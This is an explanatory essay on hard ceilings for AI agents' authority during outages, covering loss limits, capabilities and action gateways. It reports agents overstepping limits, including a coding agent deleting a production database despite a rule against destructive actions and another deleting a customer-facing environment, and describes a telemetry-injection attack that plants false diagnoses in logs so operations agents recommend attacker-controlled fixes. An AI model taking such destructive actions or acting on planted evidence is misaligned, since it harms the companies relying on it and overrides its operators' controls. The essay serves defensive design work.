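# Hard ceilings on the authority an AI agent can acquire during an incident

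## What it means to cap an agent's authority during an incident

A ceiling on an AI agent's authority is a limit that agents cannot raise with any claim, evidence or appeal to urgency. Authority here means the actions the agent can actually carry out, whatever its instructions allow. Ceilings matter most during incidents, when a system behaves abnormally and someone must act to limit the damage. Organizations often loosen their rules at such moments and let whoever understands the problem take charge. If the responders are AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools in a loop), one of them can take charge by wrongly claiming to understand the problem.

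Suppose a payment service fails at 02:00. Several agents maintain it, and a coordinating agent assigns their work. One agent says it is the database specialist and needs permission to delete and rebuild the database. It may be right, but the coordinator would see the same message from a general-purpose agent that had misread an error message, or from an agent that an attacker had taken over.

This case and its figures are invented. The outage costs $2,000 a minute. For each response, the table gives the worst harm it could do if it were the wrong choice, and how long the outage would have to last to cost as much. A failover moves traffic from the main database to a standby copy.

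| Response | Worst-case harm | Outage of the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | $20,000 | 10 minutes |
| Fail over the database | $300,000 | 2.5 hours |
| Delete and rebuild the database | $5 million | about 42 hours |

Spending ten minutes checking a restart causes as much loss as the restart could at worst, so a long check makes little sense. A check on the deletion would have to last more than 41 hours to cause as much loss as a wrong deletion.

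### Deference to expertise

A coordinator that simply said yes would be following a rule that has worked well among people, deference to expertise. Under this rule, the best-informed party decides during an anomaly, regardless of rank. The second edition of *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) lists it as the last of five principles of high-reliability organizations, which always work under trying conditions yet have fewer than their share of major accidents. The book's 2015 edition traces the idea to studies of aircraft carrier flight decks, electrical power and air traffic control. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (Roberts, Stout and Halpern, 1994) reports that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions on the two nuclear-powered carriers it studied. According to a summary of the 2001 edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, reproduced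 by the Finnish transport and communications agency Traficom, hierarchy loosens most when events move fastest.

Weick and Sutcliffe use a fire to show what can go wrong when decisions go up the hierarchy instead of to the people who know the situation best. In May 2000 a crew lit a planned 300-acre burn at Cerro Grande in New Mexico. By 3 a.m. six people were left holding a surprisingly active fire, and the burn boss phoned the regional dispatcher to ask for a fresh crew of twenty by 7:00. The burn boss knew more about the fire than the dispatcher did, but the dispatcher said he would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at 7:00. After an argument about who would pay, the crew arrived at 11:00, and two hours later the fire escaped. It destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage. The winds that drove it toward Los Alamos came only on Sunday, two days after the call, so nobody can know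 whether prompt approval would have saved the town.

This is about the strongest case against ceilings, because the dispatcher was working under one. His ceiling had two faults. It barred him from approving a crew, which was cheap and easy to reverse because an unneeded crew can go home, and for four hours he could not reach anyone with the power to approve it. A ceiling on agents that repeats either fault will prolong outages needlessly.

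Deference can also go too far, and the same fire may be an example. Paul Gleason, a legend among wildland firefighters, took over as burn boss on Friday morning. Weick and Sutcliffe raise the remote possibility that others on the scene then watched less closely because they assumed a man of his stature would catch any problem. According to Psych Safety, the principle was once called "underspecification of structures". That name is less flattering but perhaps more exact, because the organization leaves open who decides and trusts people to settle it well during the incident.

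### Why agents make the rule easy to exploit

Gleason's colleagues already knew his reputation when they deferred to him, whereas a coordinator learns of an agent's expertise through text. An agent can write "I am the database specialist" as easily when it is false as when it is true, and it has no career to lose by lying. A spoofed expertise claim is a false claim of knowledge or role that an agent makes to obtain authority. An agent that is honestly mistaken about its own competence can do the same damage.

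Developers often give AI agents impressive titles. *Belief in Authority* (2026) lists systems whose agents have roles such as CTO, Supervisor and Commander. It notes that the studies behind these systems reported better performance but didn't consider how a title might bias the other agents.

There is evidence that it does. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran controlled simulations that varied features of the interaction, such as cues of authority, while keeping the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed. When the researchers introduced an authority cue, agents later in the chain consistently overrode plans that complied with the applicable standards and sided with the apparent authority. In several cases, later safeguards also failed because agents treated the cue as decisive and did not re-examine the evidence. These were simulations,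 not live operations, but the 02:00 message is this kind of cue.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for studying risks that arise between agents in company workflows, lists thirteen such risks. They include authority bias in reviews, delegation that violates the limits of an authorization, and the gaming of capability signals in systems that route work to whichever agent claims it can do it. The list doesn't measure how often these things happen, but it suggests that an agent falsely claiming expertise could gain authority in more than one way.

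*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Teams of language models attempted a survival exercise called Lost at Sea in which one member had all the relevant expertise. The teams did substantially worse than that member, even when the prompts named the expert and pressed the others as hard as possible to defer. In older psychology research that the paper cites, human teams match their expert once they know who it is. So agents may give too much weight to a title and too little to knowledge. The two results come from different tasks and may not generalize to the same systems, but neither gives a company much reason to rely on its coordinator to judge whom to believe.

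Urgency makes these problems worse. Every minute of checking costs $2,000, and the agent requesting the permission can point this out. An attacker can choose when to attack, or cause the outage, and might feed the monitoring system false readings that seem to confirm the specialist's account.

### The ceiling as a formula

A ceiling leaves deference in place and limits what it can cost:

authority granted = min(authority that the evidence earns, fixed maximum)

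The first term is deference to expertise. It rises when the agent presents credentials, cites a log entry that fits its diagnosis or gets three other agents to vouch for it. The second term is the maximum, which the organization sets before the incident and no agent, including the coordinator, can change. The agent receives the smaller of the two, so once the first term passes the maximum, further persuasion gives the agent no more authority.

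Suppose the company measures authority by the worst harm an action could do, and has set the maximum at $300,000. An agent that has given no evidence gets no authority. An agent with decent evidence of a hung process may do a restart, which could cause at most $20,000 of harm, so the ceiling doesn't affect it. The self-described database specialist convinces the coordinator completely and would get $5 million of authority if there were no ceiling. The ceiling limits it to $300,000, which is enough to fail over to the standby copy but not to delete anything.

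Permissions can't always be measured in dollars. A more exact version of the rule replaces the minimum with an intersection, so that an agent may take an action only if the evidence supports it and it is on a list the organization drew up beforehand.

An instruction in the coordinator's prompt never to approve deletions would not count as a ceiling, because the coordinator could still approve one, and a persuasive enough message might get it to. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues simulated agents competing for resources, warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed where nothing in the environment enforced them.

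A separate maximum for each agent can fail too. Ma and colleagues give the example of several customer-service agents each issuing a credit within their own approval limit and together exceeding the company's cap on compensation for one customer. If five agents in the payment incident can each do $300,000 of harm, the company's exposure is $1.5 million. The maximum has to cover the agents' combined actions in the incident.

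### Checking the claim or capping the loss

Checking an agent's claim properly involves two different jobs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access. A cryptographic key can do the first job well, showing that the message came from the agent the company deployed as its database specialist. It can't show that the specialist's diagnosis is correct, or that nobody planted instructions in a log file the specialist read.

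A company could ask another language model to judge the diagnosis. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a weak basis for a security guarantee. Traditional systems rely on components that behave predictably, such as hardware that never executes data from a protected region of memory. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and nobody can prove that it will always enforce a policy. Even if it denies 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can use search techniques to find harmless-looking inputs that it wrongly allows.

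The difference between the two defenses is easiest to see in the expected loss from a false claim:

expected loss = chance that the claim succeeds × loss if it succeeds

Verification lowers the chance that a false claim succeeds, and a ceiling lowers the damage a successful one can do. If every successful false claim causes the maximum damage, a check that stops 99% of bogus deletion requests cuts the expected loss per request from $5 million to $50,000. A $300,000 ceiling with no check leaves an expected loss of $300,000, six times as much.

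That result holds only if the attacker makes a single false claim. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance, 69 attempts give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer. The loss on success is still $5 million. Under a ceiling that covers the whole incident, the loss stays at $300,000 however often the attacker tries. The company can use both, which reduces the expected loss from a single false claim to $3,000.

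A ceiling blocks drastic action even when the claims made to justify it are true. If the database is beyond repair and has to be rebuilt, the genuine specialist must wait for someone with the power to approve the rebuild, and fifteen minutes of waiting costs $30,000. Verification also takes time and sometimes wrongly refuses people, but a perfect check would let the real expert through, while a ceiling stops the real expert whenever the right action is drastic enough. Whether a ceiling is worthwhile depends on how often drastic action is right and how quickly a person can respond.

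### Two principles from 1975, and four designs

The reasoning behind ceilings is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting computer systems, two of which are the most relevant to ceilings. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when a permission is misused. Separation of privilege means that, where feasible, a lock should need two keys, held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

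A faked claim of expertise is a single deception, so requiring a second approval is a natural defense, as long as the second approver doesn't just take the first one's word for it.

Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because the right permissions change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a user asks to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent should have access only to that page and its comment box, but it needs different permissions once the user asks for a summary. Incidents are harder still, because nobody knows at the start what the task will be. Setting a ceiling takes less foresight, since the organization only has to know which actions would do unacceptable damage if they went wrong. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on practice at Google, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues identify those actions by assuming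 that any possible bad action will happen at some point. They invite engineers to count how many of the manual commands they type during an outage are one typo away from making it worse, an exercise that works equally well for honest and malicious agents.

Four designs put these principles into practice, and a company can combine them. Narrow permissions would let the database specialist perform only specific operations, such as restart and failover, so it could not delete anything. A quorum rule would let the deletion run only after at least k of n eligible approvers agreed. An emergency grant would give the agent an extra permission for this incident, with a fixed scope and an expiry time. Human sign-off would hold the deletion until a named person approved it, even at 02:00.

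## Sorting actions by possible damage and setting the limit

To set a ceiling, a company first lists every action that its agents' credentials permit. The list includes actions nobody would sensibly order, because an agent that is mistaken or under an attacker's control may take them anyway. For each action, an engineer records the worst harm it could do, whether the company could undo that harm, and how soon responders might need the action.

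Here is part of the list for the payment service, with invented entries as before:

| Action | Worst-case harm | Can the company undo it? | How soon might responders need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | $20,000 | Yes, though payments in progress may fail | Within a minute or two |
| Fail over the database | $300,000 | Partly, because the standby copy may lack the latest payments | Within minutes |
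| Delete and rebuild the database | $5 million | Only from a backup | Within hours |

The last column matters because the effect of a wait depends on how long the action takes. Six minutes of waiting for approval could be most of the outage if the fix is a restart that takes seconds, but would hardly lengthen an outage that needs a rebuild taking hours.

Many actions on a real list only read data. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, separates tools that read from tools that write, and the power to draft a change from the power to carry it out. An agent that can only draft could still prepare the failover, down to the exact command, and leave someone else to run it. The survey found fairly strong evidence about agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence about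 agents that change things, so for now the harm ratings for write actions will depend mostly on engineers' judgment.

### The average-cost test

A company can't check every action, since each check prolongs the outage. One way to choose which actions to check is to compare the harm from the delay with the damage a check prevents on average.

Let q be the chance that a request is wrong and H the harm a wrong one does. Without a check, the company expects to lose q·H per request. A check that catches a share s of the wrong requests cuts this to q·(1 − s)·H. But every request now waits d minutes while the outage costs c dollars a minute. The check pays when

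q·s·H > c·d

Suppose a check takes six minutes and catches 80% of wrong requests. At $2,000 a minute, the delay costs $12,000 for any action.

| Action | Chance the request is wrong | Average saving from the check | Cost of the delay | Longest check worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 5% | $800 | $12,000 | 24 seconds |
| Failover | 2% | $4,800 | $12,000 | 2.4 minutes |
| Delete and rebuild | 1% | $40,000 | $12,000 | 20 minutes |

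Only the rebuild is worth checking. The figures use the worst-case harm for H, although most wrong restarts would do far less harm, and they leave out the correct requests that a check wrongly refuses. Both simplifications make checking look better than it is, and it still isn't worthwhile for restarts and failovers. The six-minute approval delay is a guess, which a company should replace with its own measurement.

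This is sensible for honest mistakes, but it isn't a ceiling. The 2% for failovers is an average over past requests, nearly all of them honest. An attacker chooses when to lie, and for that request q is close to 1. A check on the failover would then save $240,000 on average, and even a check on the restart would pay, at $16,000 against $12,000. The coordinator can't use the right q because it doesn't know which request is the attacker's.

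The share s has a similar weakness. If an attacker learns how to fool the check, s falls toward zero and the average saving falls with it. By this test, the company should then drop the check. That is reasonable for a check that catches nothing, but it leaves the agent free to delete the database.

### A loss limit for the whole incident

The company therefore needs a number that doesn't depend on q or s. A loss limit is the largest total damage an agent may be able to cause in one incident without human approval. Suppose the company sets it at $250,000, somewhat below the $300,000 maximum in the earlier example. An action may then run without approval only if

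worst-case harm of unapproved actions so far + worst-case harm of this action ≤ $250,000

The rebuild and the failover each exceed the limit on their own, so both need approval. Twelve restarts come to $240,000, and a thirteenth would bring the total to $260,000, which is over the limit, so the agents can make twelve between them.

The limit loses the company $7,200 on average each time a failover needs approval, because the check costs $12,000 and saves an average of $4,800. This loss is roughly an insurance premium. If an approver stops one malicious failover, the company saves $300,000 less the $12,000 delay, which covers forty premiums. A company that fails over every day and has few enemies might reasonably choose a higher limit. It should base the choice on how much it can afford to lose in one night.

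Adding up harms in this way assumes that twelve restarts do at most twelve times the harm of one, which may be false. If the service runs as twelve copies and an agent restarts them all at once, nobody can pay until the copies are running again. A limit on how many restarts can run at the same time would prevent this.

### Permissions that combine

Other combinations are harder to see. An agent might have no access to the database but be able to approve another agent's access to it. An engineer who reviews permissions one at a time could find nothing wrong with either agent.

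Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a method for finding such combinations. It extends least privilege from what an agent can do itself to what it might do through other agents it can influence. The method places every resource on a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, perhaps departments at depth 1 and individual systems at depth 2. The distance between two resources is

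F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data and controls involved. Before the multiplier, two systems in different departments are 1/2 apart and two systems in the same department are 1/8 apart.

One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel counts this link as high-impact when the largest distance between the actions involved reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1/2, every link between departments counts, but no link within a department does, because doubling 1/8 gives only 1/4. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach through a chain of high-impact links.

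Suppose the payment company has a monitoring agent that can only write incident notes, and the database specialist reads them. If reading the notes counts as a link between the two, the engineer should rate the monitoring agent as though it could do whatever the specialist can. This is deliberately cautious, since the specialist may well ignore the notes.

As with a loss limit, the owner of the security policy chooses the threshold, independently of the permissions agents currently hold. But the distance doesn't measure how destructive an action is. Restarting a database and deleting it are both at distance zero because they concern the same resource. The paper supports the method with an illustrative example rather than a trial in a working company. The method could help an engineer find combinations that a list misses, but the company would still need the dollar ratings.

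### When an attacker writes the evidence

An agent usually supports its request with telemetry (the logs, performance figures and request records that a system produces about itself), and outsiders can write some of it. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security, 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider with no special access could write telemetry that steers an operations agent into a harmful fix.

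In one of their demonstrations, the attack tool sent a social network a request to follow a user who didn't exist. In place of the user's name, it put a sentence containing a false diagnosis and a fix. The diagnosis was that the web server's outdated encryption support was causing "page not found" errors. The fix was to add a new source of software packages, which the attacker would control, and upgrade the server from it. The application logged the failed request, including the planted sentence. The tool's many other bad requests set off an alert, and the agent that investigated read the log, accepted the diagnosis and recommended the attacker's fix. It also added the server's actual version number, which was not in the planted text and made the false diagnosis look better researched.

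The full experiment covered three applications, two agent designs, two language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three kinds of harmful fix. The fixes were adding a malicious package source, downgrading software to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations ran five times, for 180 trials. The applications had no faults of their own, so the attacker caused every incident.

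The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, according to the paper, although its count of 20 failures implies 89%. The success rate was 96% against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. A trial counted as a success if another language model judged that the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's. The researchers checked about 20 of these judgments by hand and found no errors. Both models are now old, and the difference between them suggests that newer ones might resist the attack better, but even the lower success rate is high.

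The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections, which openly tell a model to drop its task and do something else. None worked, even in the set-up that had been easiest to attack. The agents were fairly good at refusing a stranger's orders but bad at doubting a stranger's diagnosis, which is the more serious weakness for a company worried about spoofed expertise claims.

As a defense, Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that replaces text from outside users with neutral labels before an agent reads the telemetry, and no attack succeeded with it in place. The filter protects only the entry points the company finds during setup, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't stop an attacker who corrupts one of the agent's tools. It lowers the chance that a false claim succeeds, so it belongs with verification measures.

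The loss limit needs a stricter rule under which evidence that an attacker can write never raises it. An attacker would forge a log entry reporting a corrupted database if that could raise the limit from $250,000 to $5 million.

The experiment also gives the company a reason to split "upgrade the web server" into two entries on its list, one for installing from the company's own source and one for installing from anywhere else. These should have very different ratings. An upgrade from an attacker's package source can give the attacker control of the machine, even though the action sounds routine, with a small worst case.

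Attackers can also start incidents. In these trials, more than 100 failed requests within a minute set off the alert. If each alert gave the agents a new $250,000, ten alerts would give them $2.5 million. The running total should therefore carry over between alerts until a person resets it.

### Can the company really undo it?

If agents could undo their mistakes, the company could let them do much more. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this idea. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, a third carries out fixes and a fourth undoes them. The first two can only read the system, and only one agent may change it at a time.

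Each attempted fix works as follows:

1. The system records its current state.
2. The fixing agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. The system compares a severity score from before and after. The score is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
4. If the score is no worse, the change stays. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state, and the fixing agent can try another plan.

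STRATUS refuses any action that can't be undone, or converts it into one that can. When ordered to delete a file, for example, it moves the file to a backup volume.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69%) on one benchmark and 9 of 18 (50%) on another, while the best competing agents solved 46% and 9%. Undoing failed attempts seems to explain much of the advantage on the first benchmark. STRATUS solved only 2 of the 13 problems with one attempt at each, and 3 with retries but no undo. The full version was also slower, averaging 812 seconds per problem against 223 for its closest rival. At $2,000 a minute, the extra time would cost the payment company nearly $20,000.

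The second benchmark is weaker evidence. In eight of its problems, the fault disappeared once STRATUS restarted the failing component, and Chen and colleagues say restarting may not fix real faults that persist. Both benchmarks ran on emulated systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on the reliability of cloud-native systems, found that evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study of agent applications in production.

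The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a system worse off also depends on its undo restoring the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't achieve this for every change, such as one that involves an outside system. A payment that has already reached another bank is one example. The severity score also doesn't measure security. If an agent installed the attacker's package and the attacker then stopped sending bad requests, the alerts could clear while the malicious change stayed in place.

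Rollback can also fail to reset the agent itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which a language model's server kept data from an abandoned attempt in its working memory. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the working memory fixed every case.

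A deletion in April 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether an action is reversible. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a credential problem and deleted the storage volume holding the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the agent had reportedly ignored a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

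PocketOS's founder, Crane, and its provider, Railway, gave different accounts of the backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane said that the deletion took the production database and all of its volume-level backups. At that point he believed that three months of reservations were gone. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company also keeps disaster backups and had restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Railway stores those copies offsite, and it said that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" in its interface. Crane confirmed the recovery. The two accounts are compatible because the backups a customer could see had disappeared, while copies that only Railway could reach had survived.

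Whether a customer could undo a deletion also depended on how it was made. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, wrote that a deletion through the website's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while one through the programming interface, which the agent used, was immediate and permanent. Another customer had run into this less than two weeks earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. An engineer who had tested the undo on the dashboard would have wrongly marked the agent's deletions as reversible. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that both routes now have the 48-hour window.

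PocketOS got all its deleted data back, but only after its founder reached the provider's chief executive, and a company can't count on that to reverse a deletion at 02:00. Restoring the data also didn't make up for the lost time. At $2,000 a minute, a 30-hour outage would cost the payment company $3.6 million, more than fourteen times its loss limit.

The company should test the undo before it relies on the label. On a copy of the system, an engineer takes the action the same way the agent would, restores the earlier state and times the whole process. If the action stops all payments, a restore that takes longer than 125 minutes puts the damage over the $250,000 limit even when no data is lost. The engineer should also confirm that the agent's credentials can't delete the backups and that the restore does no damage. Railway's documentation warns that restoring a backup removes any newer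 backups.

### Fixed limits and limits that vary

A single loss limit will sometimes be wrong, because a failed restart does more harm at noon on the busiest shopping day than at 02:00 on a Tuesday. If an outage costs $20,000 a minute, a six-minute wait costs $120,000. A limit that adjusted to conditions would cause fewer pointless delays. Bilal and colleagues propose giving each level of autonomy its own permitted tools, required checks, action budget and rollback duties. Google also has autonomy levels. A company could move its agents between levels as conditions change.

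Someone or something then has to judge whether the conditions are met. If a language model reads the logs to decide whether the emergency justifies a higher limit, an attacker can fool it with planted telemetry, just as the agents were fooled. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which the model only extracts facts, and fixed rules determine what is allowed. This prevents an attacker from persuading the model to allow an action, but the attacker can still plant a false fact for the model to extract.

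It is safer to let conditions lower the limit and never raise it:

limit in force = min($250,000, limit for current conditions)

The company might lower the limit to $100,000 on its busiest days, which would allow five restarts, and take the date from a calendar that agents can't edit. A false signal can't increase the possible loss under this rule, but it can slow the response. An attacker who triggered the lower limit would make the sixth restart wait for approval. The company should therefore use few such conditions and keep some restarts available under all of them.

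The fixed maximum is too low for the $20,000-a-minute outage, though. A person can approve the failover that night. If the same thing keeps happening, the policy's owner can raise the limit afterwards, when no agent is waiting for a decision.

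## Giving agents narrow permissions and checking every action

A $250,000 loss limit won't protect the company if the database specialist holds a password that can delete the database. The company has to set up its systems so that agents can't exceed the limit even when they try. This means giving each agent permission for only a few operations and sending every requested action through an action gateway, which is software outside the model that checks each action and is the only component that can execute it.

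Taking away the specialist's deletion permission isn't enough, because the specialist can ask a more powerful agent to delete the database.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

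Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permissions for the user's output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permissions to use. A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The engineers added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

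The coordinator at the payment company can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose it has permission to do everything, because it assigns everyone's work, while the specialist may only restart and fail over. The specialist reports that the main database is corrupt and asks for a deletion. The coordinator issues the command from its own account. The database confirms that the coordinator has permission to delete, but nothing checks whether the specialist does.

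Unlike the compiler, which only did what its code required, the coordinator has to be persuaded by the specialist, though this may not be hard. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) calls language-model agents confused deputies "by construction" because they act on instructions in ordinary language that may come from an attacker.

### A capability from issue to revocation

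Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable permission to perform named operations on a named resource. To use a file, a program has to present the capability for it, rather than name the file and rely on whatever permissions the program happens to have. The Tymshare user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and didn't have one for the billing file.

Suppose whoever owns the payment company's security policy issues the specialist a capability that covers restart and failover on the main database. If the specialist needs the coordinator to act on the database, it passes on this capability, and the coordinator uses only that capability to carry out the request. A request to delete fails because the capability doesn't cover deletion.

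This works only if the coordinator has no deletion capability of its own, because a persuasive message might still lead it to use one. Capabilities remove the confusion about whose authority is in use, but they don't make an agent harder to mislead. The coordinator needs to read reports and assign tasks, neither of which requires the power to delete anything.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain how delegation works. A program can pass on only a capability that it holds, and only to a program that it can already reach. It can also pass on less than it holds. The specialist might give a helper agent the power to restart but not to fail over, and the helper could narrow this further before passing it on. Nobody along the chain can widen it:

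permissions received = permissions the giver holds ∩ permissions the giver passes on

When the helper uses the capability, the system checks only whether the capability covers the requested operation. Capabilities are useful against false claims of expertise because the helper's title and its account of the outage don't affect this check.

Revocation looks harder, since the specialist may have passed its capability to several other agents. *Capability Myths Demolished* solves this with a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the resource. The policy's owner gives the specialist access to the forwarder instead of the database, and keeps a switch that stops the relaying. The switch also cuts off the helper, whose requests go through the same forwarder.

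Revoking a credential can still take time to have an effect. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, point out that systems may keep copies of the credential and that requests already under way will finish. If a deletion takes two seconds, revocation will usually come too late to stop it.

Many companies control access with roles and lists of permitted users instead of capabilities. They can get part of the protection that capabilities provide by checking the original requester's permissions at the point where the action happens. Microsoft advises in its security guidance for agents that every tool should check roles and scope again on each call instead of trusting the coordinating software. If a tool relies on a check that was supposed to happen elsewhere and didn't, the action goes through unchecked.

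### Separate identities for investigating and repairing

An agent that investigates an outage has to read a great deal, including logs that outsiders can write to. An agent that repairs the service has to change things but needs to read much less. If one agent does both jobs under one identity, it is highly exposed to planted text and also has the power to act on it.

Companies can gradually give an agent too much access. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than it intended. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and a further approval for high-impact actions such as deletion.

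Splitting investigation from repair doesn't make the diagnosis more reliable, because an investigator that has read a planted log entry can still pass a false diagnosis to the repairing agent. But the investigator can't act on that diagnosis, and the repairing agent can perform only the few operations it is permitted.

An outage at Amazon in December 2025 shows what can happen when an agent works with permissions meant for a person, though accounts of the cause differ. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that cites four people familiar with the matter. In their account, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper reported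 that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which the company would normally require.

Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It received no customer inquiries about it. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. The newspaper reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false". Amazon has since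 added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

In both accounts the permissions were too broad, and a ceiling that kept the role from deleting the environment would have prevented the outage whoever was to blame. It remains unclear how often agents choose drastic fixes, and neither side published figures. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, while a senior employee told the newspaper that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

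### Google's action gateway

Narrow roles don't limit how often agents act. Two agents with permission to restart the service could restart it a hundred times, so something has to check their requests together. Google has built a gateway that does this. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes it under several names, including Actus. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running.

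At Google, an agent called AI Operator investigates alerts and chooses a fix, but it can't run the fix itself. It sends a request to the gateway, which does the following:

1. It gives the agent a filtered list of available actions, such as moving traffic away from a group of servers.
2. It turns the agent's choice into a concrete plan.
3. It performs a dry run, which predicts the plan's effects without changing anything.
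4. It checks that the action targets an open incident and looks for other actions in progress.
5. If the risk is high or the system is in an unusual state, it sends the request to a person for approval, even if the agent could normally act alone.
6. It runs the plan and keeps checking whether it worked.

The gateway also limits how often actions can run and checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity before moving traffic. Engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' power to act without approval across the whole company.

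How much an agent may do alone depends on its autonomy level:

| Level | What automation does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | At most monitoring | Investigate, approve and carry out every action |
| L1, assisted | Monitors and investigates | Approve and carry out every action |
| L2, partial | Also carries out changes | Approve each plan |
| L3, high | Also approves limited actions in well-defined situations | Handle new situations that need several steps |
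| L4, full | Manages the whole incident, including trying other fixes and rolling back | No fixed part in the response |

Google's table and text are inconsistent about whether monitoring is automatic at L0. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An agent can advance to L3 only for specific situations, and only after sustained success measured against responses that human experts have verified.

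The automatic downgrade in step 5 is a good feature because it can only reduce what an agent may do alone. Some of the other checks would protect less against an attacker. The operations agents that Pasquini and colleagues fooled were investigating an incident that the attacker had caused, so a check for an open incident would have passed. A dry run of the database deletion would show that the database will disappear, but not whether the diagnosis behind the request is right.

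Giving an agent more authority because of its track record has the same weakness as the average-cost test, since an agent that handled every past incident well may still be fooled by the first planted log entry it reads. The payment company could reasonably use a track record to decide which restarts need no approval, but it shouldn't use one to raise the loss limit.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but give no figures for how often the gateway stopped a harmful action or delayed a good one.

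### How much a gateway stops

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a similar design. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher working alone, with experiments run on a single Windows computer. In the design, a planner drafts actions, and a gate allows each one, blocks it or sends it to a human for approval. An executor runs the cleared actions, and an auditor reviews the records. Jing assumed that an attacker controls everything the agent writes but can't alter the gate, its rules or its records.

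The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, 31 attempts to tamper with an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. A disguise might be an unusual way of writing a file's location, or a Python script that does the work of a forbidden command. Jing tested eight variants of the system. These four show most of the progression, with the attack figures covering the 117 disguised attacks that could actually have run:

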